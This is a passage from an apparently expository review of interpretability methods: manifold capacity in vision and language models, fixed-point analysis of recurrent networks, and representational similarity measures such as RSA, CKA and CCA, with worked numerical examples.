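With R = 1 and D = 10, this is 0.2, so 1,000 units could support about 200 such classes, compared with 2,000 points. Gardner's full expression gives a somewhat lower figure:

| R | D | (1 + R⁻²)/D | With Gardner's full expression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 5 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 10.1 | 1.24 |

The short formula holds only when R√D is well above 1, so it fails in the last row, where it gives a capacity above the maximum of 2. Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, use a newer version that multiplies the short formula by a third quantity, utility, which lies between 0 and 1 and approaches 0 as the clouds shrink to points. When R is large, R⁻² is negligible and capacity is about 1/D. Shrinking a very large cloud slightly therefore barely raises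 capacity, while reducing its dimension still raises it.

All of this assumes that the clouds have unrelated positions and orientations. If the centres of some classes lie close together, random labels will often put neighbours on opposite sides, and capacity falls. The same clustering would help a readout that only had to separate animals from vehicles. Shared directions of variation can raise capacity. If all P flat spaces in the extreme case varied along the same D directions, the readout would have to ignore only D dimensions instead of PD, and capacity would return almost to 2.

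### Untangling in vision networks

In 2007 James DiCarlo and David Cox proposed that the visual system "untangles" objects, meaning that successive brain areas transform overlapping, folded clouds of activity until a linear readout can separate them. Cohen, Chung and colleagues (2020), in *Separability and geometry of object manifolds in deep neural networks*, used capacity to look for this untangling in three image-recognition networks, AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50.

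They used the theory to estimate capacity at each layer from the networks' responses to 50 classes of photographs. They also measured capacity directly. To do this, they projected the responses onto n random directions, gave the classes random labels, and found the n at which half of the labellings were separable. The measured capacity is 50 divided by that n. The two methods agreed well.

Capacity rose through all three networks, mostly in the last layers. In AlexNet, the average dimension of a cloud fell from above 80 in the early layers to about 20, and the radius fell from above 1.4 to 0.8. According to the short formula, the drop in dimension multiplies capacity by about four and the drop in radius by about 1.7. Cohen and colleagues also concluded that dimension mattered more. The class centres became less correlated too, which raised capacity further.

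Setting negative values to zero tended to reduce the radius and correlations but raised the dimension. Pooling neighbouring values reduced the radius and dimension but usually increased correlations. Only sequences of operations gave consistent improvement, and only with trained weights; an untrained AlexNet improved very little.

A second control shuffled the photographs among the classes. If each class is M unrelated points, a readout has to separate M·P points in all, so capacity is 2/M. Capacity therefore depends on how many examples per class the analyst uses, and capacities are comparable only when those numbers match. At the pixel level, the real classes were almost indistinguishable from shuffled ones.

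Cohen and colleagues also enlarged the clouds and randomised the positions of their centres, and capacity changed as the theory predicts. They describe this as causal evidence, but they recalculated capacity from the altered clouds without passing them through the rest of the network. The experiment therefore confirms the relation between geometry and capacity but doesn't test whether AlexNet's outputs depend on either.

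Smaller, flatter clouds are better only for the classes the analyst measured. Chou and colleagues trained many networks to similar accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of images in ten classes, then fitted new linear readouts to the networks' activity on images from other classes. Networks whose original clouds had lower dimension and utility did worse. The researchers also used these two measures to choose between pairs of published networks that shared a design but differed in training. They picked the network that transferred better in 92 of 126 comparisons (73%), whereas choosing by accuracy on the original task was right only 37% of the time. The prediction was much weaker for vision transformers, and it did not extend to blurred or noisy images of the original classes, where ordinary test accuracy was the best guide.

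### Representation and readout in language models

A language model classifies a sentence by producing the category's name as its next word. It can fail because the categories are poorly separated in its activity, or because its output matrix reads that activity along the wrong directions. Capacity concerns only the first problem, because it depends on which readouts are possible, not on the readout the model has.

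Kirsanov, Chou and colleagues (2025) used this distinction in *The Geometry of Prompting* to compare three ways of adapting a model to a task. The first was a written instruction that listed the categories. The second was 1 to 40 solved examples, or demonstrations. The third was a soft prompt, a short series of vectors that they optimised by gradient descent and placed before the text, leaving the model's weights unchanged.

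Their main model was the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, and they repeated the work on Gemma 2 2B. They had another model write 1,000 test sentences, each with a sentiment, a topic and an intent, with five categories of each. They computed capacity at every layer, once from the average state over the sentence's tokens and once from the state at the last token, where the model produces its answer. Their labels set one category against the rest instead of being random, so their capacity values are not directly comparable with those for vision networks.

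The three methods changed the geometry in different places:

- Demonstrations made the sentiment categories more separable in the early and middle layers, at the sentence's own tokens. This happened even when the examples had shuffled labels, so it seems to come from seeing similar sentences and not from learning which label goes with which.
- Instructions had little effect there, but they raised capacity at the last token from about layer 8 onwards.
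- Soft prompts acted mainly in the later layers, although they gave higher accuracy than demonstrations.

With few demonstrations, capacity did not track accuracy. Across different sets of five examples, accuracy ranged from below 0.1 to about 0.6, while capacity at the final layer barely changed. Even the least accurate sets gave higher capacity than the instruction did, although the instruction was more accurate than small sets of examples. Kirsanov and colleagues infer that the bad examples left the representation intact and that the errors came from the readout.

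This is a reasonable inference, but they didn't test it by fitting a new readout to the activity from the failed runs. Guessing among five categories would give an accuracy of 0.2, so a score below 0.1 also needs explaining. They counted any word other than the correct category as an error, even words that were not categories, so some of the failures may have been answers in the wrong format.

The study also shows that capacity depends on the choice of classes. Grouping the same sentences by sentiment, topic or intent gives three capacities for the same activity. Demonstrations of one task raised capacity for the other groupings in the middle layers but lowered it in the final layers, a loss that an analyst looking only at the demonstrated task would have missed. Some variables have no natural classes, such as a running count that a network encodes as a position along a curve.

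Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Two Speeds of Learning*, apply the same distinction to training. They studied grokking, in which a network gets its training examples right long before it does well on new ones. Their tasks included adding numbers modulo 113 and combining rearrangements of five objects. At each stage of training they measured the critical dimension, which is the number of random directions needed to keep the classes separable half the time. It falls as capacity rises. On test examples, between about 5% and 50% of the total fall came before accuracy began to jump. The representation was improving gradually while the readout still favoured the training examples.

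They also found that transformers and simpler networks without attention changed the alignment of their clouds in opposite ways on the same tasks. This is evidence that the two kinds of network produce similar behaviour through different calculations, but it doesn't identify those calculations. They measured only the final layer, so the analysis doesn't show the steps that produced the separation.

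### Capacity during a chain of reasoning

*Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chun, Polo and Chung, 2026) tracked capacity as a model wrote out its solution to a problem. The main task was to evaluate a nested true-or-false expression with 31 two-input operations. The model, Ministral 3 8B Reasoning, worked through the operations in order, writing down each result. It got 254 of 256 final answers right (99%), compared with 59% when it had to answer immediately.

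They recorded the residual stream at layer 20 at matching points in the 256 solutions and grouped the states by the correct value of one operation. They then computed N*, the number of random dimensions needed to separate the "true" states from the "false" ones, and defined capacity as 2/N*. If the states were unrelated to the value, N* would be about 128 by Cover's count, and capacity would be about 0.016.

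The capacity for each operation rose sharply just before the model wrote its result, then fell almost to the random baseline. It rose again by a smaller amount when a later operation used that result as an input. But linear probes could still recover the result with over 90% accuracy while the model was working on the next two operations.

Probe accuracy and capacity can disagree because a probe searches for the best direction. It can succeed even if the value makes only a small difference along one direction and the states vary far more along others. Random directions mostly pick up that other variation, so a value has high capacity only if it is prominent in the activity as a whole. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a readout can fit any labelling of a few hundred states, so a probe's accuracy depends on how the researcher trains and tests it. Capacity avoids this problem because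 computing it involves no such training. But it requires every state to be on the correct side, so a few unusual inputs can lower it while hardly affecting a probe's accuracy.

Chun and colleagues interpret high probe accuracy as a sign that the model has retained a value, and high capacity as a sign that the value is ready for use. They propose that the model makes a value prominent when a calculation requires it, then compresses it to leave room for others. The dimensionality of the activity stayed at around 10 throughout, which fits this account.

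The pattern also appeared outside logic puzzles, in a task where the model read a paragraph about an applicant, compared facts such as age and income with thresholds, and combined the results. Two other models showed it on the logic puzzles, although one of them got only 78% of the final answers right.

The capacity for the inputs still rose when the model had to write asterisks in place of the line that normally stated them. This suggests that an input doesn't become prominent only because the model is about to write it down. For left-hand inputs, the direction that best separated true from false was much the same wherever the input occurred in the expression. The same was true of right-hand inputs. This consistency suggests that the model applies one local procedure repeatedly.

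The claim that the model clears away old values is less well supported. A value can remain in the residual stream at the token where the model first wrote it, and an attention head can read it from there later. Capacity at later tokens could then be low because little of the value has reached them. Chun and colleagues found that attention to an input's earlier tokens was correlated with that input's capacity at the current token (r = 0.72). This fits their account, but it also fits the simpler one, in which attention brings in a value when it is needed and the model doesn't have to clear anything.

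They did not alter the activity itself, so we don't know whether the model needs the rise in capacity. One could test this by making an input less prominent when the model uses it, without erasing it, and checking whether the next result is wrong. The result might still be correct, because capacity is defined for a linear readout and the model's later layers are nonlinear. In the toy network, for example, squaring u2 gives exclusive-or without u3.

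## How does fixed-point analysis recover what a recurrent network computes?

We can learn from capacity whether a linear readout could separate the states a network reaches, but not how the network gets from one state to the next. A recurrent network applies the same update rule at every step, so we can study the rule itself. In fixed-point analysis, we find the states that the rule leaves unchanged and work out how activity moves around them. The method doesn't suit an ordinary transformer, where each layer has its own weights, although some language models loop through the same layers.

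### The procedure

Sussillo and Barak, in *Opening the Black Box* (2013), set out the method that most later work follows. They described it for networks that change continuously in time. For a network that updates in steps, hₜ = F(hₜ₋₁, xₜ), it goes like this:

1. Hold the input at a constant value, often zero, and write F(h) for the update with that input.
2. Define q(h) = ½‖F(h) − h‖². This is half the squared distance that the state would move in one step, so it is zero at fixed points and nowhere else.
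3. Run the network on its task and pick many of the states it visits. From each one, minimise q by changing the state while leaving the weights alone.
4. Keep the fixed points, where q is zero to within numerical precision, and also the slow points, where q is merely very small.
5. At each of these points, compute the Jacobian J, the matrix of derivatives that says how a small change in the state changes the next state. A small displacement δ from a fixed point becomes roughly Jδ after one step and J²δ after two. Replacing F with J in this way is called linearisation.
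6. Find the eigenvalues of J. If Jv = λv, each step multiplies a displacement along v by λ.

A small displacement from a fixed point along an eigenvector shrinks if the eigenvalue λ has magnitude below 1 and grows if the magnitude is above 1. Complex eigenvalues come in pairs and make the state rotate. A fixed point is an attractor if all its eigenvalues have magnitude below 1. If some are below 1 and others above, it is a saddle, which activity approaches along some directions and leaves along others.

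We could find attractors more simply by letting the network run until it settles. Running it backwards would find the points that repel activity in every direction. Neither method finds saddles, which is the main reason to minimise q. Sussillo and Barak thought saddles with only a few unstable directions were especially important, because such a saddle can draw in activity from a large region and send it to one of two attractors.

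### A memory with one unit

For example, a network with a single unit and the update h → tanh(2h), where tanh is an S-shaped function whose output stays between −1 and 1, has fixed points where h = tanh(2h). These are 0 and about ±0.96. With one unit, the Jacobian is just the slope of the update, 2(1 − tanh²(2h)). At a fixed point tanh(2h) equals h, so the slope is 2(1 − h²), which is 2 at 0 and about 0.17 at ±0.96. Small displacements from 0 therefore double at each step, while small displacements from ±0.96 shrink to about a sixth of their size.

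Starting at 0.1, the state moves to 0.20, 0.38, 0.64, 0.85 and 0.94, and settles at 0.96. Starting at −0.1, it settles at −0.96. The unit thus stores one bit, the sign of its starting state. By contrast, gradient descent on q from any start between −0.44 and 0.44 leads to 0, the one fixed point that the running network moves away from.

To change the stored bit, an input has to push the state past the unstable point at 0, which is the threshold between the two memories. Suppose the update is tanh(2h + x), where the input x is zero except for pulses that last one step. From −0.96, a pulse of 1.8 takes the state to about −0.11, and the state then returns to −0.96. A pulse of 2 takes it to about 0.08, and it continues to 0.96.

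A constant input changes the fixed points. If x stays above about 0.53, the two lower ones disappear and every state ends up positive. But at x = 0.54 the state moves by less than 0.004 per step around −0.71, so it takes dozens of steps to pass that region. Sussillo and Barak call this the ghost of a fixed point. In a task that lasted only ten steps, a ghost would hold a memory almost as well as a real attractor, so an analysis that discarded slow points could miss the network's memory mechanism.

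### The three-bit flip-flop

Sussillo and Barak applied the method to a network of 1,000 units that stores three bits. Each of its three inputs is usually zero but sometimes sends a brief pulse of +1 or −1. The matching output must show the sign of the last pulse on its own input and ignore the other two inputs. The network therefore needs 2³ = 8 memories. Nobody designed how it stores them, since training only adjusted the weights to make the outputs correct.

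The researchers ran the network through every one-bit change of memory, picked 600 of the states it visited, and minimised q from each with the inputs at zero. This found 26 fixed points. Eight were attractors, one for each memory, arranged like the corners of a cube. Sixteen were saddles with a single unstable direction. When the researchers started the network just to either side of one of these saddles, its state moved to a memory. The remaining two fixed points had four unstable directions each and no obvious use. Because there were 16 saddles and a cube has only 12 edges, some pairs of neighbouring memories had more than one saddle between them, unlike in networks that people design by hand to store patterns.

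A saddle between two memories doesn't prove that the network uses it, so Sussillo and Barak chose one transition and increased the pulse in small steps from 0 to its usual size of 1. Larger pulses brought the state closer to the saddle, until one carried it across to the new memory, as with the single unit above. This is good evidence that the network uses the saddle, because the fixed points accounted for its response to partial pulses even though it had trained only on full-size ones.

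The method can also explain activity that never settles. A second network, with 200 units, received a constant input that specified one of 51 frequencies and had to produce a sine wave at that frequency. For each of the 51 input values, the network had a fixed point in the middle of the oscillation, with two unstable directions that formed a rotating pair. The rotation speed given by the eigenvalues closely matched the required frequency. The oscillations passed far from the fixed points, where the linear approximation might not have held. Sussillo and Barak checked this and found that the approximation's main term was at least twice as large as the leading correction along every path.

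### Why an eigenvalue near 1 is a memory

The flip-flop network has to remember one of eight possibilities, but a network that keeps a running total needs a continuous range of fixed points because the total can take any value.

Suppose that J has an eigenvalue λ between 0 and 1 along some direction. After t steps, a displacement along that direction has shrunk by a factor of λᵗ. If we write λᵗ as e^(−t/τ), we get

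τ = 1/|ln λ|

which is the number of steps it takes for the displacement to fall to about 37% of its original size. At λ = 0.9 this is about 10 steps, at 0.99 about 100, and at 0.999 about 1,000. If λ were exactly 1, the displacement would last for ever.

A line attractor is a line of fixed points with an eigenvalue of 1 along the line and smaller eigenvalues in every other direction. An input's push along the line persists, while its push in any other direction decays, so the state's position on the line can hold a running total.

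Trained networks usually only approximate this. Sussillo and Barak trained a 100-unit network to output the average of the last two pulses it had received, which requires it to remember two numbers. They found only two true fixed points, but also a two-dimensional sheet of slow points. Activity drifted across the sheet so slowly that they had to simulate 1,000 seconds to trace it, while a normal trial took about 30. When they added random noise to the weights, the sheet became less stable but stayed in roughly the same place, and the network still performed the task reasonably well.

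### Adding up the sentiment of a review

In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) applied fixed-point analysis to networks that read a review one word at a time and judge whether it is positive or negative. They trained four architectures: the simple recurrent network and three gated ones (the LSTM, the GRU and the update-gate RNN), which use learned multipliers to control how much of the old state to keep. The data were 500,000 Yelp reviews, 50,000 IMDB film reviews and 11,855 sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. They analysed the best network for each combination of architecture and dataset.

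The activity of individual units in the LSTM looked impossible to interpret, but two or three principal components explained about 90% of the variance in activity across 1,000 Yelp reviews. Plotted along these components, the state moved gradually towards one end for positive reviews and the other for negative ones. The plot alone is weak evidence, since random walks also give smooth, low-dimensional plots, but the fixed points provide better evidence. With the input set to zero, the researchers found about 500 approximate fixed points for each architecture. In the LSTM, these points lay along a curve aligned with the readout. When the researchers cut off the input at random moments, the state came almost to rest within a few steps.

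The eigenvalues showed how long the network retained information along each direction. In the LSTM trained on Yelp reviews, the slowest direction had a decay time of roughly 1,000 words and the next two roughly 100. The average Yelp review is about 175 words long, so very few directions can carry information from the beginning of a review to the end.

To see what the network stores, we can follow one word through the linear approximation. If the word x comes k steps before the end, its effect on the final state is

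Σ λᵏ · r · (ℓ · Bx)

where the sum runs over the eigenvalues. B is the matrix of derivatives of the update with respect to the input, so Bx is the word's immediate effect. The left eigenvector ℓ measures how much of this effect enters a given mode of activity, λᵏ is the share that survives, and the right eigenvector r is the direction in which the state ends up displaced. For the slowest mode, ℓ · Bx was large and of opposite sign for words like "great" and "horrible", and close to zero for neutral words. The corresponding r pointed along the curve of fixed points. So the network adds a positive or negative amount for each word and keeps the total as a position on the curve.

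This explains much more than a probe that reads sentiment from the final state, because it describes how each word changes the total and why the total lasts. It is still approximate, since predicting the next state from the nearest fixed point gave an error of about 10%, and these errors built up over many steps. When Maheswaranathan and colleagues ran the linearised LSTM through whole reviews, it classified them much less accurately than the real one. A linear model trained directly came within about 3% of the LSTM, so the lower accuracy came from accumulated error rather than a limit on what linear models can do.

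The mechanism also leaves out word order. A bag-of-words model, which adds up a fixed weight for each word, classified 93.4% of the Yelp reviews correctly, compared with 95.1% for the LSTM and 95.8% for the GRU. It beat all four networks on IMDB. Adding up word weights could therefore account for most of the networks' success, but not for the gated networks' advantage on Yelp.

### Words that change the meaning of other words

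In *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020) traced the GRU's advantage over a bag-of-words model to phrases such as "not bad" and "extremely good". Shuffling the words of each Yelp review lowered the GRU's accuracy by about 4%, to near the bag-of-words level.

The researchers looked for words that change how the network responds to the next word. Starting from a point on the line attractor, they gave the network one of the 10,000 most common words and measured how much it changed B, which describes the effect of the next input on the state. Most words changed B little, but "not", "never", "very" and "definitely" changed it a lot. These modifiers push the state off the line, into a region where the next word has a different effect. After "not", for example, positive words raise the total less, or even lower it. The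 modifier's effect fades as the state returns to the line over about 5 to 10 words.

Two directions explained 96% of the variance in these displacements. The original plot did not show them because the first two principal components of the network's activity contain almost none of this movement. An analyst who kept only those components would have seen the line attractor but missed how the network handles negation.

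Maheswaranathan and Sussillo then removed the component of the state that lay in the modifier directions at every step. The network could still add up positive and negative words, but "not" and "extremely" lost their effect, and accuracy fell to about the level for shuffled reviews. Removing a random set of directions had a negligible effect. The network's starting state also lay in the modifier region, where it acts like a weak "extremely" and gives extra weight to the opening words. When they moved the starting state out of that region, the network classified 68 fewer test reviews correctly.

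They also built what they had learned into a bag-of-words model. They let each modifier change the weights of the words after it, with an effect that decayed over time, and gave extra weight to the beginning and end of the review. Accuracy on Yelp rose from 93.57% to 95.63%, closing about 90% of the gap to the GRU's 95.84%. Together with the removal experiment, this result strongly supports the explanation, although similar accuracy doesn't prove that two systems compute in the same way.

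Much of this computation happens in transients, movements that die away before the state comes to rest. The fixed points provided a baseline, but to understand negation the researchers had to linearise the network around its state just after the modifier.

Transients can be large even when every eigenvalue has magnitude below 1. Suppose J has the rows (0.5, 10) and (0, 0.5). Both eigenvalues are 0.5, so every displacement eventually decays. But the displacement (0, 1) becomes (10, 0.5) after one step and is still about (5, 0.06) after four. Such a system could amplify an input and use the result well before it settles, and this can't be seen from the eigenvalues alone.

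### Dynamical motifs

The networks discussed so far each performed one task. In *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024) trained each network on 15 tasks like those neuroscientists give to animals. In most of these tasks, the network sees one or two directions on a circle and responds in a direction that depends on a rule. In MemoryPro, the network sees a direction, remembers it after it disappears, and responds in the same direction when a "go" signal arrives. MemoryAnti is the same, except that the network responds in the opposite direction.

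Apart from noise, the inputs stay constant within each stage of a trial and change between stages, so each stage has its own set of fixed points. In a network trained only on MemoryPro, the fixed points of the memory stage formed a ring, and a position on the ring could store a stimulus direction. During this stage, position on the ring did not affect the readout. When the "go" signal came, the ring rotated into dimensions that do affect the readout, and the network produced its response.

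The researchers tested whether the two rings were the same structure by changing the input from its memory value to its response value in steps of 5% and finding the fixed points at each step. The ring moved smoothly and never broke up. They then gradually changed the rule input from one task to another and found that MemoryPro and MemoryAnti also shared a ring. They call a reusable pattern of activity around fixed points a dynamical motif. In the 15-task networks, tasks that required memory of a direction shared a ring, and tasks that required memory of a category shared a pair of attractors. Much larger networks without noise also shared motifs, so a shortage of units doesn't seem to be the reason for the sharing.

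Driscoll and colleagues used lesions to test whether a motif depends on particular units. They grouped units by the task stages in which their activity varied most, then set the output of one group at a time to zero. In each of their six examples, the damage was largely confined to tasks that used the corresponding motif. Removing the group associated with delayed responses hardly changed the fixed points while the network was receiving a direction as input. But it prevented the ring from rotating into the readout's directions at the response stage, and performance on the delayed-response tasks fell.

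These results link groups of units to both the fixed points and the behaviour. They don't directly test the fixed points, because removing the units changes many things about the network at once. The boundaries between groups were also somewhat arbitrary, and for two of the six lesions the researchers combined neighbouring groups. Lesions of this kind work best in networks whose units can't have negative activity. In networks that use tanh, which allows negative values, the same clusters of tasks existed but did not correspond to separate groups of units.

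Driscoll and colleagues also tested reuse by training a network on some of the tasks, freezing its weights, and then teaching it MemoryAnti by adjusting only the new task's rule input. Prior training on two tasks, one with the "opposite direction" motif and one with the memory motif, worked about as well as training on all 14 others. If the earlier tasks lacked the "opposite direction" motif, learning was much slower or failed. Since the connections between units could not change, the network had to perform the new task largely with dynamics it already had.

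A smooth path between two sets of fixed points is good evidence that two tasks share a motif. But if the fixed points jump or disappear along the way, another path between the same inputs might still connect them. Nobody can check every path, so the comparison cannot rule out a shared motif.

### Training a network to be easier to linearise

Fixed-point analysis requires a separate search after training, and it produces a list of points but no rule for choosing which one to use for a given state. Analysts usually choose the nearest point, but errors then build up, as they did in the sentiment networks. Smith, Linderman and Sussillo (2021), in *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems*, tried to remove these problems by making the analysis part of training.

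A switching linear system follows one linear rule for a while, then changes to another. In their version, a second small network takes the current state a and outputs a nearby point e, which should be a fixed or slow point of the recurrent network. The next state is then

a(next) = e + J(a − e) + B(x − x*)

where J and B are the recurrent network's own derivatives at e and x* is the reference input. The researchers train everything together. The training rewards correct answers from both the recurrent network and the linear system, and it penalises any movement at e and any gap between the two systems' states.

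On a three-bit memory task and a task of adding up one of two noisy signals, the linear system could follow the recurrent network through whole trials. Its error was much smaller than the standard method's, even though the standard method restarted from the true state at every step. When Smith and colleagues used their system in a model of recordings from 202 neurons in a monkey making reaching movements, it ended up using essentially the same linear rule at every moment of every trial.

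But the extra training can change the network we want to explain. On the three-bit task, an ordinary GRU had the familiar attractors with saddles between them. The jointly trained GRU instead relied on eight points where some eigenvalues were very close to 1, even when joint training began with the ordinary GRU's finished weights. On the other two problems, the solution changed little. Joint training is therefore a good way to get a network we can understand, but it isn't a neutral way to study an existing one. It could also help find the limits of fixed-point analysis, because a task on which joint training fails may require dynamics that no set of local linear rules describes well.

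### Where the search and the approximation can fail

The function q can have many local minima, so a search finds only the points that its starting states lead to. Starting from states the network visits is sensible but does not guarantee a complete list. If the search misses a saddle, the analyst may misjudge where the boundary between two memories lies.

The results also depend on how slow a point must be to count as a fixed point. Driscoll and colleagues accepted values of q from 10⁻³ down to 10⁻¹⁵, choosing case by case. *JEDI* (2026), which uses fixed points to check a method for inferring dynamics from recorded activity, set its limit at 10⁻¹⁵ for a trained network and 10⁻⁹ for recordings from the motor cortex. The number of fixed points found along a line mostly reflects the number of searches and the threshold. The shape the points trace is more informative, and in the sentiment networks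 it stayed similar when the researchers changed the threshold.

Linearisation is better justified at some fixed points than at others. The Hartman–Grobman theorem guarantees that a nonlinear system close enough to a fixed point behaves qualitatively like its linear approximation. But the theorem doesn't apply if an eigenvalue has a size of exactly 1, which is the ideal value for memory. Near such a point, the small terms left out by linearisation can determine whether a stored value drifts. Smith and colleagues say this hasn't caused major trouble in practice.

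Changing inputs are a more basic difficulty, because each fixed point is defined for one value of the input. Driscoll and colleagues avoided this by keeping inputs constant within each stage of a task, and they warn that their analysis may not capture tasks such as tracking a moving target. In the sentiment networks, the input changes with every word, but the zero-input fixed points are still useful because most words move the state only a little.

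*Riding the Fixed-Point Curve* (2026) studies a network whose fixed point moves, the Continuous Thought Machine, which classifies an image over a series of internal steps. At each step the network had one attracting fixed point, but it had moved by the next step, and the state followed one step behind. An untrained version also had attracting fixed points, so the attraction came from the architecture, not from learning. Knowing that the state approaches a fixed point therefore explains little about such a system unless we also know what moves the fixed point.

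### Memory without the expected fixed points

Networks trained separately on the same task often end up with the same arrangement of fixed points, and *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026) calls such solutions dynamically equivalent. However, the task does not necessarily require that arrangement, as Qian and Pehlevan (2025) showed in *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*.

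They used the three-bit flip-flop, MemoryPro, and a task in which a cue selects which of two noisy signals to add up. For each task they trained 40 ordinary networks, ten at each of four scales of initial weights. These networks found the expected solutions. They then trained a new network with a penalty that was larger the better a linear map could predict an ordinary network's activity from the new network's activity. The penalty ignored the activity that the readout uses, because all networks with the right outputs must share it. A second new network had to differ from both the ordinary network and the first new one.

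The new networks did the tasks in unfamiliar ways:

- On the flip-flop, the first alternative had no stable fixed point for any of the eight memories. The second had a fixed point at each corner of the cube, but none of them was stable.
- On the adding task, the ordinary networks had one line attractor for each cue. The alternatives had oscillating activity, and the shape of the path, more than its location, showed which signal the network was adding up.
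- On MemoryPro, the first alternative had no ring of fixed points. Its activity rotated throughout the memory stage, and the direction in state space that encoded the remembered angle rotated too.

The ordinary networks usually performed better in conditions like those in training, and the alternatives' flip-flop outputs had small visible errors. But some alternatives did better in harder conditions. On MemoryPro, the first alternative clearly outperformed the ordinary networks when noise was high and the memory stage filled most of the trial, although it did much worse when the memory stage was short. These differences make it unlikely that the alternatives were just the usual solution in a different form.

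This undermines the inference from a task to a mechanism, so we can't assume that a network or an animal has an attractor just because it remembers something. Agreement among 40 ordinary networks is evidence about what the usual training methods tend to find, and those methods may favour simple solutions more than evolution or learning in the brain does. The tasks are also short. Flip-flop trials lasted 100 steps, and a network can remember something for that long without a state that would hold it indefinitely.

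The study doesn't undermine fixed-point analysis of a particular network. The account of negation in the GRU is based on measurements of that network and the effects of altering its state, so other possible solutions don't make it wrong. Qian and Pehlevan used fixed-point analysis themselves to show how their alternatives differed. Since none of the ordinary networks trained without the penalty learned an alternative, the expected solution remains a reasonable first guess for a network trained in the usual way on one of these tasks.

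Fixed-point analysis is less informative about the alternatives themselves. An unstable fixed point with a rotating pair of eigenvalues explains why nearby activity spirals outwards, but not what stops the spiral from growing or how a remembered angle survives the rotation. A network can also store information in a stable cycle, which a search for fixed points will never find. To explain such a memory, we would have to follow the Jacobian along the whole path, or shift the state to a different point in its rotation and check whether the remembered value changes as predicted. Qian and Pehlevan varied the noise and the timing of the trials but did not shift the state this way.

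## How can two networks be compared when their units do not match?

If we train two networks on the same task from different random starting weights, they may perform equally well even though no unit in one behaves like any unit in the other. They may also have different numbers of units. But we can give both networks the same inputs and check whether inputs that produce similar states in one network also produce similar states in the other. Most similarity measures are based on this idea. Newer measures for recurrent networks compare the rules by which the states change, because networks with the same outputs can have different dynamics. The alternative flip-flop networks are an example.

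### From units to inputs

Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues described in 2008, has three steps:

1. Give both systems the same n inputs and record the population's state for each.
2. Within each system, measure the distance between the states for every pair of inputs. This gives n(n − 1)/2 distances.
3. Correlate the two lists of distances.

The second step no longer involves individual units, so we can compare a brain area with 200 recorded cells to a layer with 4,096 coordinates. The result depends on the choice of distance. Rotating a set of states doesn't change the Euclidean distances between them. But many researchers instead use one minus the correlation between two activation vectors. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) points out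 that this makes RSA sensitive to rotation.

Centered kernel alignment (CKA), which Simon Kornblith and colleagues brought to the study of deep networks in 2019, uses products instead of distances. Let X and Y hold the two networks' activity, with one row per input and one column per unit, and subtract each column's mean. The entries of XXᵀ are the dot products between the states for each pair of inputs, and YYᵀ holds the same for the other network. Linear CKA treats each of these matrices as one long vector and takes the cosine of the angle between them, which simplifies to

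CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

Here ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score is 1 if the two sets of dot products are the same up to a constant factor, and 0 if every unit in one network is uncorrelated with every unit in the other. Kang, Canatar and Chung (2025), in *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons*, note that CKA and RSA become equivalent if RSA includes an extra centring step.

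### Rotating and stretching a square

Suppose a network with two units responds to four inputs with the states (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), which form the corners of a square. If a second network's states form the same square rotated by any angle, the dot products between states are the same in both networks, so CKA is 1.

Now suppose that the second network has the original square with its first coordinate multiplied by ten. XᵀX has 4 in both diagonal places, YᵀY has 400 and 4, and YᵀX has 40 and 4. The other entries are zero. So

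CKA = (40² + 4²) / (√(4² + 4²) · √(400² + 4²)) ≈ 0.71

Every linear readout of the first network still works on the second if we divide its weight on the first coordinate by ten, so the two networks contain the same linearly readable information. Stretching the first coordinate further would barely change the score, which approaches 1/√2, or about 0.707. We would also get 0.707 if the second network had lost the second coordinate, so we can't tell from a score of about 0.71 whether it kept both variables or lost one.

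Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) is unaffected by such stretching. It finds a weighted sum of the first network's units and a weighted sum of the second's whose values are as strongly correlated as possible across the inputs. It then repeats this, with each new pair of sums uncorrelated with the earlier pairs. The score is the average of the correlations. The stretched square scores 1 because the weights can undo any invertible linear transformation.

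Orthogonal Procrustes distance compares the two sets of states more directly. We scale both sets to the same overall size, rotate or reflect one to fit the other as closely as possible, and measure the remaining distance between them.

| Measure | Rotation | Same rescaling of all axes | Stretching one axis | Stretched square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA (Euclidean distance) | ignores | ignores | responds | correlation 0.50 |
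| Linear CKA | ignores | ignores | responds | 0.71 |
| Procrustes | ignores | ignores | responds | squared distance 0.45, from a range of 0 to 2 |
| CCA | ignores | ignores | ignores | 1 |

The RSA figure uses an ordinary correlation between the distances. If we correlate their ranks instead, as many researchers do, it rises to 0.87.

Kang and colleagues give a formula that explains why CKA and CCA disagree. Each principal component has a pattern of values across the inputs. Both measures add up the squared overlaps between one network's patterns and the other's. CCA counts every overlap equally, while CKA weights each by the variances of the two components. In the stretched square, the second coordinate has only 1% of the variance, so it barely affects CKA.

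Whether a similarity measure should ignore invertible linear transformations depends on the question. In the word-vector example from *Toy Models of Superposition*, multiplying the vectors by an invertible matrix and adjusting the next weights to compensate leaves the model's calculations unchanged. CKA could give these two versions of the model a score well below 1, which seems wrong if we want to know whether they compute the same thing. But Murphy and colleagues mention that batch normalisation, a common operation in image networks, is an invertible linear transformation that does change a network's behaviour. Stretching also matters when there is noise, because noise obscures small coordinates more easily.

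CCA's flexibility is a drawback when there are few inputs. The toy network's three units have four states that don't lie in one plane, so weighted sums of u1, u2 and u3 can produce any centred pattern of values over the four inputs. The same is true of any three-unit network whose four states don't lie in one plane, so CCA gives any two such networks a score of 1. In general, a high CCA score is evidence of similarity only when there are many more inputs than units.

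### Do the measures notice changes that matter?

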